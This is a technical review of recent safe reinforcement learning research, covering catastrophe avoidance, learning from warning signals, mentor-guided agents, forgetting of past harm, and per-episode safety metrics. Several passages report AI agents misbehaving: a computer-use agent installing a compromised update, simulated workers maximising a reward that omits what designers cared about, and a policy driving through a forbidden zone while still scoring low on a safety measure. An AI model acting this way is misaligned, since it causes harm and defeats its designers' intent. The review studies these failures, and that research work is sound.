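*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit problem to show that an agent's initial beliefs can determine whether it avoids a catastrophe. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses between options called arms, and its choices don't change any state. Here one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is better. In a safe world there is nothing else to learn, but in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000.

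A Bayesian agent starts with a probability that its world is risky and updates it as it plays. The greedy version picks the arm with the highest expected reward. The Thompson version draws a possible world at random according to its beliefs and picks the best arm for that world. The infra-Bayesian agent values each arm by its expected reward in the less favourable type of world, without assigning a probability to the world being risky.

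| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Initial belief that the world is risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
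| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The regret figures imply that each run had 100 pulls and that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. An agent that pulls the trapped arm all 100 times therefore has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is close to the catastrophe rates of the two agents with the wrong belief. Their median regret corresponds to only 62 to 64 pulls of the trapped arm, so in many runs they apparently switched arms after a catastrophe revealed the danger.

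The greedy agent's belief also had to be extremely wrong for it to risk the trap. An agent that knows which arm has the higher reward gains 0.4 per pull by choosing it, but in a risky world the trap reduces reward by an average of 10 per pull. The agent therefore avoids that arm as soon as it gives the risky world a probability above 4%. With the correct belief, it did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

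Worst-case caution greatly reduces performance when the world is safe. In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the poorer arm almost every time and lost nearly all of the 40 units at stake.

The agent has the same choices after a reward of −1,000, so the reward is not strictly a trap, although no run is long enough to earn the loss back. The risk also stays the same from one pull to the next. The experiment therefore tests beliefs about a rare catastrophe, not exploration when damage accumulates.

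### Measuring wear by wearing

A worker could explore more safely if he knew how quickly his own body wears. In Maass's September 2026 study, each body's hidden wear resistance κ sets how fast its integrity M falls:

M_{t+1} = M_t − d_t / κ

where d_t is the wear that the year's work would cause in a body with κ = 1. His Proposition 2 compares two bodies that do the same work. To a first approximation, the difference between them after t years is

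M_t(κ_1) − M_t(κ_2) = (1/κ_2 − 1/κ_1) · (d_1 + … + d_t)

Without any wear, the difference is zero, which is why an adaptive shield has to allow some.

Suppose two bodies have resistances of 1 and 1.25, and yearly wear is 0.01. The less resistant body loses 0.01 a year and the more resistant one loses 0.008, so the difference between them grows by 0.002 a year.

| Years of work | M with κ = 1 | M with κ = 1.25 | Difference |
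|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.950 | 0.960 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.020 |

If a reading of M has a standard error of 0.01, the difference reaches two standard errors after ten years. By then, the less resistant body has lost 0.10 of its integrity. A stricter test needs more wear. Maass's formula for the required total is

d_1 + … + d_t ≈ (z_α + z_β) · σ / |1/κ_1 − 1/κ_2|

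where σ is the reading error and the two z values depend on how often the test may err. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they are 1.64 and 0.84. The required wear is then 0.124, or a little over twelve years of work.

This calculation uses a single reading. If the worker takes one reading a year and the errors are independent, the combined readings give a two-sigma result after about seven years. With a hundred independent readings a year, they would give that result after one year, with wear of 0.01. So, by the proposition, learning κ always causes some wear, but a good sensor can keep it small. Not all of the wear is due to learning, since the worker would have done much of the same work anyway and earned money from it.

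Maass makes a stronger claim in his abstract, that an agent with a single body "cannot learn how fast that body wears". This claim depends on the sensor in his simulation. Its pain-like signal contains random noise and a personal sensitivity that stays fixed for life, so averaging many readings doesn't remove the effect of that sensitivity. Maass tried to predict κ across 3,000 simulated bodies from everything the agent observes, and at ages 20 to 40 the observations explained at most 4% of its variation. The same signal without noise or personal differences explained 63% at age 20 and 75% at age 40. The state of the tissue, observed directly, explained at least 87%. Maass accepts that a finer signal would make estimation possible again.

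Accidents are so rare that a whole career provides very little evidence about a worker's risk. Suppose a worker wants to know whether his yearly risk is 0.1% or 0.5%. Maass shows that the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least 1 − H · |p_1 − p_2|, where H is the number of years and p_1 and p_2 are the two possible risks. Over 49 years this bound is about 0.80, while guessing without any data gives 1.

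### Asking a mentor

An agent can also avoid dangerous trials by asking someone who already knows what to do. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent acts for T steps without resets, and at any step it may ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and receives no other feedback. Its regret is the mentor's total reward minus its own when both start from the same state. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help can both shrink towards zero as T grows.

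They get there by adapting an ordinary prediction algorithm in three steps, each of which carries a guarantee over to a harder problem:

1. The original algorithm predicts the mentor's action and learns the right answer every time. The adapted agent asks at random on about k of the T steps and learns only from those answers. If the original makes at most R mistakes over k steps, the agent makes at most (T/k) · R over all T steps on average.
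2. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for an earlier state in which the mentor chose the same action. If the nearest one is within a distance ε, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks and copies the mentor.
3. The same agent then faces the full problem, in which its actions determine the states it reaches. If its actions lead to nearly the same states as the mentor's would, the two runs probably stay together. If they separate, the agent loses at most T. Regret is therefore at most T + 1 times the total added risk from step 2.

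The second step relies on local generalization, the assumption that using the mentor's advice from another state adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two states. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, each mistake adds at most a 1% risk of an irreparable error.

The table shows these bounds for a problem with a one-dimensional state, L = 1, and an original algorithm that makes at most five mistakes.

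| Steps T | Distance ε | Random questions | Mistakes, at most | Total added risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 million | 500 | 0.05 |

The agent asks the mentor about unfamiliar states in addition to asking at random. It makes more mistakes in the longer run, but the mentor's advice comes from states much closer to the ones the agent faces, so the total risk falls. Over 49 steps, the same formulas give a bound above 1, which is uninformative.

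With n dimensions, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. With ten dimensions, 100 million steps would allow about 43 million questions, ignoring constant factors. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear" and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of distance between states and a known class of policies that contains the mentor's.

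Local generalization can fail when the damage limit is sharp. If hard running is safe at damage 3.99 and fatal at 4.01, advice from the first state is disastrous in the second. L would have to be at least 50 to cover these two states, and no finite L would cover states arbitrarily close to each other on opposite sides of the limit.

### When neither can see the danger

The guarantee assumes that the agent observes the full state. Suppose it observes only that the machine is running normally. In the first period it asks the mentor, who recommends running hard. Every later period looks the same, so the distance to a familiar state is 0 and the agent doesn't ask again. It breaks the machine in the fifth period, even if the mentor has a damage gauge and would have told it to stop. A random question then wouldn't help, because in familiar states the agent uses the answer only to improve later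 predictions.

As with a shield, adding a count of hard periods to the state solves this problem for new machines that all wear at the same rate, but not for second-hand machines. With the count, the agent asks before the fifth hard period because it has never been in that state before.

If the mentor has no gauge either, its advice is limited by its experience with other machines. An operator who has broken a machine of the same type knows to stop after four hard periods, and the agent can learn this without breaking one itself. But an operator who has never seen a failure may recommend running hard every time. Both would then break their machines, even though the agent would match the mentor perfectly and have zero regret.

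Even an experienced mentor can misjudge what pace is safe for an apprentice, because bodies differ. Suppose a bricklayer with a wear resistance of 1.25 has found a pace at which his knees last 40 years. At the same pace, the knees of an apprentice with a resistance of 1 last 32. If the mentor sees only the apprentice's pain signals, Proposition 2 applies to the mentor too, so he can't identify the difference before the apprentice's knees have worn. A mentor who has followed many workers could still recommend a pace that suits the most fragile of them.

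Plaut and colleagues prove their result relative to the mentor, so a safe agent requires a safe mentor. They describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can eventually do better than its mentor. The result assumes a finite number of states and a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. When damage is hidden, finding a mentor who takes only safe actions is the difficult part.

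### Repair starts with detection

Even reversible damage goes unrepaired if nobody notices it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that have already caused harm while operating a computer, for instance by installing a software update from a compromised server. It uses a model trained on human preferences to choose among repair plans, but assumes that an outside classifier has already recognised the harm. In the update example, every step looked safe to the agent, so without that classifier it would have had no reason to start a repair.

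A bricklayer with D at 0.16 is in a similar position. Rest would heal the damage, but neither his pay nor his pain signal gives him much reason to rest. Detecting a loss of M could at most lead him to protect the tissue he has left.

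## Warning signals and the memory of harm

Animals detect harm to their tissues through nociception, and engineers have begun to copy it. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026), a study of how a robot arm should pull back when someone touches it, defines artificial nociception as detecting and encoding potentially damaging stimulation "rather than subjective pain". The simulated workers in Maass's September 2026 study feel wear only in this sense. A reflex is enough against a single blow, but a worker facing slow wear has to change its work, so it must remember which work caused the signal.

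### A signal that stops with the work

In Maass's model, an agent has one body and keeps the same decision rule for life. Each activity produces a signal equal to its load on the joint multiplied by a factor that grows as the tissue wears. Noise and the body's own sensitivity then distort this signal.

Maass calls this signal load-gated because it exists only while the agent does the harmful work, so a worn knee at rest produces no signal. The bricklayer's signal instead depended only on damage, and it changed very little at the damage levels he reached during his career. The agent can tell from a load-gated signal which activity causes it, but not how fast its body wears.

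The main simulation follows floor layers, who choose among eight kinds of work. For each kind, the agent keeps an estimate of its yield and an estimate of its felt cost. Once a year it chooses the shares of time a_j that solve

maximise Σ a_j · yield_j subject to Σ a_j · felt cost_j ≤ τ

within limits on how much of each kind of work the trade offers. The ceiling τ is the felt load of a fresh knee on the usual mix of work, multiplied by 4.4/3.0. That is the contact pressure at which cartilage starts to fail under repeated loading, divided by the normal peak pressure. The career ends when the worker can no longer produce half of a healthy worker's output.

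After each year, the agent updates its estimates for the work it did. Its other estimates drift back to their starting values at a forgetting rate between 0 (it keeps everything) and 1 (it keeps only last year's readings). The starting value for felt cost is 0, so the agent expects no felt cost from work it has never done.

### Lemma 1 with three activities

Three of Maass's activities show what this rule does. Laying floors yields 100, laying carpet 90 and laying screed (the levelling base under a floor) 75. Their loads are 90, 75 and 55, so suppose the agent feels them as 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55. Suppose also that the ceiling is 0.60, the knee does not wear, and the agent forgets nothing.

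| Year | Felt costs the agent knows | Shares it chooses | Actual felt cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100% laying | 0.90 |
| 2 | laying | 67% laying, 33% carpet | 0.85 |
| 3 | laying and carpet | 67% laying, 33% screed | 0.78 |
| 4 | all three | 25% carpet, 75% screed | 0.60 |

By year 2, the agent has learned that laying has a harm of 0.90, so the ceiling limits laying to two-thirds of its time. It assigns no harm to the other activities, so it chooses carpet, which has the highest reward among them, although screed is less harmful. By the first half of Lemma 1, when the ceiling forces a change, the agent moves to the highest-reward activity whose harm it has not yet experienced. It does not keep to the ceiling until year 4, after it has experienced the harm of all three activities.

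If the agent remembers only last year's readings, then in year 4 it has forgotten the harm from carpet and goes back to it. For the rest of its career it alternates between carpet and screed, laying floors two-thirds of the time and exceeding the ceiling every year.

If the agent loses even last year's readings before it chooses, every felt cost is 0 at every decision, so the ceiling never restricts it and it lays floors full-time for life. This second half of the lemma holds because the agent decides before the year's signal arrives and has discarded that signal by the next decision. A worker who could ease off in the afternoon because his knee hurt in the morning would not need a memory for that.

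The first half needs a qualification, because Maass's proof shows which untried activity the agent prefers but not that it must choose an untried one. If carpet yielded 95 and the agent felt only 0.50 of harm from it, the agent would meet the ceiling in year 3 with 25% laying and 75% carpet, settle there, and never try screed.

The lemma also depends on the agent assuming that untried work has no felt cost. An agent that knew all three felt costs at the start would choose the year-4 mix immediately. Maass tested this by giving floor layers advance estimates of felt cost. Memory accounted for 76% of the gain when the estimates were zero, 60% when they matched the felt costs on a fresh knee, and none when they were somewhat too high.

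### Two thousand floor layers

Maass ran each way of working on the same 2,000 simulated bodies, from age 16 to at most 65.

| Agent | Works to age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal, last year's readings only | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal with memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Caution from the first day, no signal | 61.5 | 34.4 |

With both the warning signal and the memory of harm, the agent's career lasts an average of 4.4 years longer than at full effort. About 69% of bodies gain years and none lose any, though 23% lose some output. The agent produces slightly less per working year (about 0.83 against 0.86), but the extra years raise its total output on average.

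Maass describes the agent in the second row as having no retention, but it keeps last year's readings. Its gain also depends on how the solver breaks ties between equally good plans, so its final age varies from 55.7 to 56.2. In a separate run on 1,000 bodies, agents that kept no readings gained nothing, as the lemma predicts.

Memory helps by keeping the agent from returning to the heavy work after giving it up. An agent with only last year's readings gives up the heavy work and returns to it 6.6 times in a career, whereas an agent with full memory never returns to it. In their last five working years, the agent with a short memory spends 70% of its time on its knees, and the agent with full memory spends 44%. By age 50, the agent with full memory has 16% less cartilage damage than one without a signal, and the agent with a short memory has 6% less.

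The size of the gain depends on how much the wear reduces knee movement. Maass ran the simulation with losses of 8, 18 and 27 degrees and chose 18 as the main case. He writes that none of his corrections to the simulations had made the effect smaller, a pattern that biased debugging would also produce, so he used a register of 325,549 Swedish construction workers as an outside check on this choice. Of these workers, 18.5% took a disability pension, and 2.1% of those pensions began before age 40.

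| Lost movement | Agents with signal and memory who lose their work | Of these, before age 40 | Years gained | Output gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 9.9% | 0% | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| 18° | 43.5% | 7.6% | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 27° | 71.7% | 17.1% | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Only the middle case is within a factor of four of the register's figures on both measures. That is a loose fit, and the mildest case is closer on the overall rate. If real knees resemble the mildest case, the signal adds about a year and a half of work and slightly reduces output.

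The benefit of memory also did not carry over to agents that learned by PPO. Among trained floor layers, 1.8% lost their work with both signal and memory, 1.2% without the memory, and 8.8% without the signal. The agents without the memory could still see the highest signal of the past five years, which is itself a form of memory. When Maass removed that too, in a version where the knee can also tear, working lives averaged 46.9 years, compared with 46.3 with nothing removed. He had predicted the opposite and suggests that the smaller input was easier to learn from.

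### When a signal pays

Maass gives three conditions for a warning signal to be worth having:

- Nobody can predict which body or machine is at risk from what.
- Avoiding the threat costs little.
- Ignoring the threat costs a lot.

He proves them in a simple model of sudden incidents. Heavy work carries a risk p of an incident per step before the first one and a higher risk p⁺ afterwards. Light work always has risk p but pays c less. With R steps left after the first incident, switching to light work changes the total by

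R · [(p⁺ − p) · L − c]

where L is the cost of an incident. Suppose the monthly risk rises from 1% to 14%, and an incident costs two months' pay. Switching then pays if light work costs less than 26% of monthly pay.

A warning signal adds nothing if all agents face the same danger at the same time, because a fixed schedule would do as well. It also adds nothing if light work yields too little reward to justify switching, or if the agent can collect all its rewards before the failure, as with the machine that earns most by breaking in its last period. An agent that detects an incident but immediately forgets it can change its behavior for at most one step, so it gets at most 1/R of the benefit.

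Each condition is necessary in this model, but Maass doesn't claim that the three together are sufficient. He also writes that the floor-layer simulation fails the third condition for a single body, yet the signal adds 4.4 years there, so his general claim that a signal is worth having "only" under these conditions is too broad for slow wear.

His sensitivity tests illustrate the second condition. In the version with knee tears, he made the gentler work pay only 60% as much as laying and raised the minimum output for keeping the job from 50 to 60. Protective agents then lost about ten years of work because they could not produce enough without kneeling.

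### A care robot, a rover and a fleet

Maass ran the same comparison on three kinds of machine. The figures are average months of service.

| Agent | Care robot | Rover | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 52 | 120 | 75 |
| Caution, no signal | 168 | 301 | 86 |
| Signal alone | 323 | 316 | 76 |
| Signal with memory | 289 | 318 | 100 or more |

The care robot lifts patients until it loses its certification. The warning signal lengthens its service sixfold, but adding memory shortens that service by 34 months. The robot measures the wear on each motor and has information on how much each activity loads each motor, so it can estimate the damage from activities it has never tried. It no longer treats untried activities as harmless, and it moves straight to its gentlest activity. It spends 44% of its time on that activity with memory, compared with 24% with the signal alone. Maass regards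 the higher share as too much protection.

The rover does not meet the first condition, because its wear depends only on load. In 87% of runs, the ranking of its parts by wear did not change after the first month. Caution alone accounted for 181 of the 196 extra months.

Maass built the fleet to test all three conditions, and he recorded his prediction beforehand. Each machine has a hidden defect that makes one of eight kinds of work dangerous for it. All eight bring about the same reward, so a machine loses little by switching. A first incident makes the next one 14 times as likely, a figure taken from data on disk drives. A third incident puts the machine permanently out of service.

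He trained agents with PPO on this task. With both the signal and the memory, the typical run wrote off 15% of its machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory. This is better evidence for memory than the floor layers provide, because the agents learned their own response.

However, only eight of 18 runs reached the low-loss policy, and with PPO's usual bonus for varied actions the typical loss was 38%. Every machine in this fleet also had a defect, whereas field data suggest that only 2–9% of machines do. When 9% were defective, 61% of the defective machines were written off even with the better setting, compared with 76% without a signal.

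The memory does not have to be a separate component. When Maass replaced PPO with a gradient-free search method, agents without the separate memory lost no machines. They could see their own previous action, so they kept a record of what to avoid by repeating a safe choice.

### Caution and work rules

An obvious objection, based on the floor-layer table, is that caution from the first day gives 61.5 years without any signal. Maass replies that caution requires knowing which work is gentlest, which a newcomer to the trade doesn't know. He compares the newcomer to patients with Charcot joints, who cannot feel an injured joint and keep putting weight on it. Cautious workers also produce less, 34.4 compared with 36.1.

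The reply holds for a body that starts with no information, but workers in real trades have apprenticeships and safety manuals. Maass's own tests show how much such information helps. An agent that has no signal but assumes 1.25 times the standard felt costs produces 37.0, more than the agent with signal and memory. One that assumes twice the standard costs works to 61.6. Training on many bodies supplies similar knowledge, so the signal adds only 0.65 years to a PPO-trained floor layer.

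The other objection concerns work rules. Real floor layers kneel for about 41% of the day, and Maass uses this figure as the minimum for laying work because the floors have to be laid. When he also makes it the maximum for every body, the signal's effect changes from a gain of 4.4 years to a loss of 1.0, and 43.6% of bodies lose working years.

Maass replies that 41% is what workers who can feel their knees end up doing, so imposing it on a body without a pain signal gives that body the benefit of the workers' pain. He accepts limiting the simulation to what the trade offers, but not to what workers choose. He concludes that a signal "is not needed" where a rule caps exposure.

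That is a fair argument about how to measure what the signal contributes. It doesn't help an employer decide whether to introduce a rule, because the employer can use the measurement wherever it comes from. Under the rule, the signal is also worse than unnecessary, since it shortens the average career by a year.

### Forgetting a catastrophe during training

Maass's agents forget within a life, but a learner can also forget between episodes. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this in deep Q-networks, which do Q-learning with a neural network trained on stored experience. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it become rare in the training data, so the network forgets the danger and the agent repeats the mistake.

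One method trains a second network to predict the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. This network learns from two permanent stores, one of states that shortly preceded a catastrophe and one of safe states. The method subtracts λ times the predicted chance from the value the agent learns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the average reward falls by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 per step.

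Lipton and colleagues found that the warning must come early enough for the agent to avoid catastrophe. If the network predicts danger only a step or two ahead, it may signal danger only where catastrophe is already unavoidable.

This method fails on the twenty-period machine because the damage is hidden. Every period looks the same until the machine fails, so both stores contain the same observation. The network trains on equal numbers of examples from each store, so it predicts a 50% chance of failure in every period. The agent therefore can't tell when a failure is near, even though it keeps a permanent store of past failures.

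### Harm that returns after the penalty fades

*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) examines forgetting on platforms such as recommendation systems. A harmful post brings engagement first and complaints later, and the platform responds with a penalty that fades when the complaints stop. For example, a penalty that shrinks by 2% per step is below 2% of its original size after 200 steps. If the post then returns, it can spread as it did before, which Hiremath calls replay.

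His test for it has three phases:

1. Exposure: a stimulus, such as a post, spreads through a network for 500 steps.
2. Washout: the experimenter removes the stimulus for 200 steps.
3. Replay: the experimenter restores the original visible state, clears the agent's memory and introduces the same stimulus for another 500 steps.

The policy stays frozen throughout, and only records held by the environment carry over. Re-amplification is the stimulus's peak reach in the replay divided by its peak reach in the exposure. A value of 1 means the stimulus spread as far in the replay as it did in the exposure.

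Hiremath then proves a no-go theorem. If the next visible state depends only on the present visible state and the action, the two runs have the same distribution, so no measure of spread can differ between them on average. Both runs start in the same state, so the frozen policy chooses its first action with the same probabilities in each. The next state therefore has the same distribution in both runs, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

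Most of this conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. They fix the starting state, the policy and the environment's response, and they erase the agent's memory, so nothing could make the second run different from the first. The theorem therefore doesn't show that memory is useless to an agent. A recurrent agent in the experiments scored 1.00, but the test had cleared the memory that might have helped it.

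The theorem also does not cover a machine that wears, because the environment's response then depends on its history. A hard period at damage 4 looks the same as one at damage 0 but ends in failure, so the second exposure is more dangerous than the first.

### Scars on the platform

Hiremath's remedy, Regret-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), puts the memory in the platform. Each region of the network has a trace G, which rises with harm and fades, and a scar H, which grows while the trace is above a threshold:

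H_{t+1} = H_t + η · max(0, G_t − threshold)

The platform multiplies the chance of moving into a region by exp(−w_G · G − w_H · H), subject to a lower limit, then rescales the chances to add up to 1. With Hiremath's weight w_H = 2, a scar of 0.5 lowers a stimulus's chance of entering a harmful region from 50% to about 27%, even after the trace has faded to zero.

He tested the method on simulated networks of 250 nodes, where harm registers 50 steps after the spread that caused it. Returns are relative to those of an agent trained on reward alone.

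| Method | Re-amplification | Return in replay |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent agent, memory cleared | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Agent sees traces and scars, platform unchanged | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Shield tuned to match RAPO's return | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| RAPO | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| RAPO, switched off during replay | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Re-amplification falls from 0.98 to 0.33 when the platform acts on the scars instead of only showing them to the agent. The agent that only sees the scars could have changed its actions, since the test doesn't clear the scars. But it had only three actions (aggressive, moderate or conservative spreading), so it had few ways to avoid a harmful region.

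The last row supports Hiremath's claim that changing the transitions suppresses replay, because most of the spread reappears when he switches the changes off. It also contradicts his claim that those changes cause the lost return. If they did, the return should recover towards 0.96 without them, but it stays at 0.82. The trained policy may be causing the loss.

RAPO works only where a platform controls what happens next. Hiremath notes that in a physical system, RAPO could act only through outside controls, such as limits on actions. For a worn joint or machine, it would amount to a shield that keeps a record of past incidents.

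Permanent scars also preserve mistakes. If the platform attributes a delayed harm to the wrong region, it keeps suppressing harmless activity there. Even a correct scar can outlast the danger. Hiremath tested scars that fade slowly and found a re-amplification of 0.38, almost as low as with permanent ones. However, the washout lasted only 200 steps, too short to show what happens once the scars have faded.

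## What return and averages hide

Very different careers can produce the same return. Suppose two workers with a body-mass index of 22 work at full effort under the bricklayer formulas of Maass and Janzen. The block layer spends all his time laying blocks. Damage starts to cut his pay at about 39, and he earns nothing from 52, although he keeps his job until 65. The scaffolder spends 15% of his time laying blocks and the rest on scaffold work. He stops laying blocks at 52, and the work-share rule ends his career within a year.

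| | Block layer | Scaffolder |
|---|---|---|
| Career ends at | 65 | 53 |
| Return | about 31 | about 31 |
| M at the end | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The scaffolder and the block layer could each have earned about 40, but they needed different help. A shield that enforced the work-share rule would have kept the scaffolder in work until 65, but it would not have changed anything for the block layer, who needed lighter work in his twenties and thirties. Maass and Janzen separate completion from optimality for this reason, and their argument holds on this point.

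Their scale has problems too. It ranks the block layer above the scaffolder because the block layer reached the horizon, although his knees are ruined and he has had no pay for 13 years. (The capacity check might have stopped him earlier.) It also puts a career that ends at 21 in the same class as one that ends at 64. Completion requires a zero probability of ending early, which no test can confirm, because even a thousand careers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

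### Leaving early keeps the knees healthy

M has the opposite bias to return, because it favours agents that stop working early. Before age 45, the hardest possible work lowers a healthy bricklayer's M by 0.0135 a year. The PPO-trained agents lost their jobs at an average age of 27.8, and an agent that leaves at that age has an M of at least 0.84, however badly it worked. The dynamic-programming reference finishes a full career with an M of 0.794, so any agent that leaves before about 31 has a higher M.

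For this reason, Maass and Janzen don't compare M for careers that ended early. They point out that reporting only M would mislead readers about these agents, while reporting only the age of exit would lead readers to conclude that fixed shares had solved the problem.

Comparing workers at the same age would remove most of the bias. Another option is to divide the tissue lost by the return earned. The block layer lost about 0.030 of M per unit of return, and the scaffolder about 0.011.

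### Does a higher M mean a higher return?

For agents that finish, Maass and Janzen use the final M as a stand-in for value. They claim that the two rise together, so a policy with a lower M than the reference must also have a lower return. But M is not in the reward formula and affects reward only indirectly, by speeding up later damage.

A worker who turns up every day but makes no effort is a counterexample to the claim. The work-share rule counts only his time, so he reaches 65. He retires with an M of 1, well above the reference, and a return of 0.

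Run 7 of the low-start experiment is a milder case. It ended with M at 0.846, while the reference ended at 0.794, and Maass and Janzen note that its effort was below 0.20, the lowest available to the reference. If its effort was 0.14 to 0.17 in all activities, it earned 31–35% of full pay. A constant effort of 0.20 earns 38% and still keeps damage low enough for full capacity. The reference could have chosen that plan, so its return should be higher than run 7's even though its M is lower.

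The early-maximum policy, which eight of the ten original runs learned, is the more important case. Its M ended 0.271 below the reference, but Maass and Janzen report no return for any learned policy. The table gives estimates of its return, calculated from their formulas for a worker with a body-mass index of 22 who only lays blocks. His effort falls linearly between the reported levels of 1.00 at age 16, about 0.70 at 30 and 0.22 at 60. The table covers two damage rates, the one implied by the printed damage formula and the higher one that Maass and Janzen use to calculate the critical horizon.

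| Damage per year at full effort | Return, constant effort of 0.20 | Return, early-maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | about 19 | about 34 |
| 0.075 | about 19 | about 9 |

At the higher rate, early maximum effort is a bad mistake because it leaves the worker unable to earn anything from about age 29. At the lower rate, it earns nearly twice as much as steady low effort. Damage then never reaches 0.30, so the lost tissue does not reduce his pay. An agent that chose this plan would be doing what it is rewarded for, and the fault would be in the reward, which omits the condition of the knee.

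Adding a payment for tissue kept at retirement would not easily reverse the ranking. At the lower rate, constant low effort would rank higher only if an intact knee were worth more than 60 years of full pay.

The published numbers do not show which rate the simulator uses, and they do not quite fit the printed formulas. In run 4 of the low-start experiment, effort was between 0.21 and 0.24 at every reported age. Even full-time block laying at that effort should leave M at about 0.83, but the reported value is 0.793. Either the agent worked harder at its other activities, or tissue wears faster in the code than in the printed formula.

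The best evidence that the agents failed is that the best plan found by the CMA-ES search only matched the reference's reward. The search could have chosen maximum effort at the start, so it should have found such a plan if one earned much more. However, it did not cover all the plans available to the trained agents.

Maass and Janzen report a "reward collapse" in run 7 of the original experiment. If reward fell as the agent approached the reference's level of effort, its earlier, harder work may have earned more. The collapse could also have been a temporary instability, since the run partly recovered.

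The experiments show that agents with fixed shares reach 65 with less tissue than the reference, but not that they earn less. Until someone reports the returns, it is unclear whether the agents failed to maximise the reward or maximised a reward that omits what the designers cared about. The returns could be calculated from the same test careers that produced the values of M.

### Violations in the worst episodes

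An average over episodes can hide differences in the same way that a total over one episode does.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies this problem in Craftax, a survival game. In one task, the agent must not kill harmless creatures, which are an easy source of food. An agent without this restriction kills at least one in 95% of episodes.

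They compared four kinds of training. One subtracts a penalty for each killing and may also end the episode. Another gives killings a fixed weight in the reward, and a third adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to meet an average budget. The fourth scores each episode separately. With R as the episode's game score and v as the number of killings, an agent allowed one killing per episode maximises the average of

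R / (1 + e^(−12(1.5 − v))) − v

An episode with a game score of 35 is worth 35 with no killings, 33.9 with one and −1.9 with two. A bad episode therefore loses nearly all its credit, and good conduct elsewhere cannot make up for it.

On a plot of average return against average violations, all four methods lie on the same curve. Singh and colleagues expected this. Both averages depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, and policies with the same averages can distribute their violations differently, as the worker's yearly lottery and his single lottery do. The differences appear in the individual episodes:

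| Training | Average return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison with the fixed-weight agent is not quite fair. Singh and colleagues matched the agents by return, but the fixed-weight agent killed nearly twice as often per step, so part of its worse tail comes from a higher average. The Lagrangian agent had almost the same return and rate of killing as the agent with separate scores, and the difference between those two is small.

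The gap was wider in a second task, which limits how much wood the agent may cut. The agent with separate scores had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. One training run collapsed in that task, and each method had only three runs.

To test whether extra information explained the results, Singh and colleagues also gave a fixed-weight agent the running totals that the per-episode agent sees. This agent's worst episodes resembled those of other fixed-weight agents with a similar return, which suggests that the per-episode agent's results came from its objective.

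They test every agent in a version of the game where violations do not end the episode. Otherwise, an agent stopped at its first killing could never record a second, and it would look safer than it is.

Singh and colleagues accept that an average is the right measure when violations are interchangeable, as with a limit on long-run power use.

### Long violations and short ones

Two episodes with the same total cost can also differ in when the costs occur. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) illustrates this with two paths past a forbidden zone. Their total costs are similar, but one path stays in the zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three.

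Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by episode length. It takes the highest value in each batch of training episodes and averages these values over batches. In a 50-step episode, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06.

On the hardest navigation task, two algorithms each took unsafe steps 11% of the time during training. But in the last third of training, their scores in the worst tenth of batches were 0.20 and 0.50, so one of them stayed in danger for much longer at a time.

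A policy can score low and still be unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a predecessor of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, scored only 0.19 on that task. It had learned to drive the shortest route, which went through the forbidden zone, and its cost was 9 when the limit was 5.

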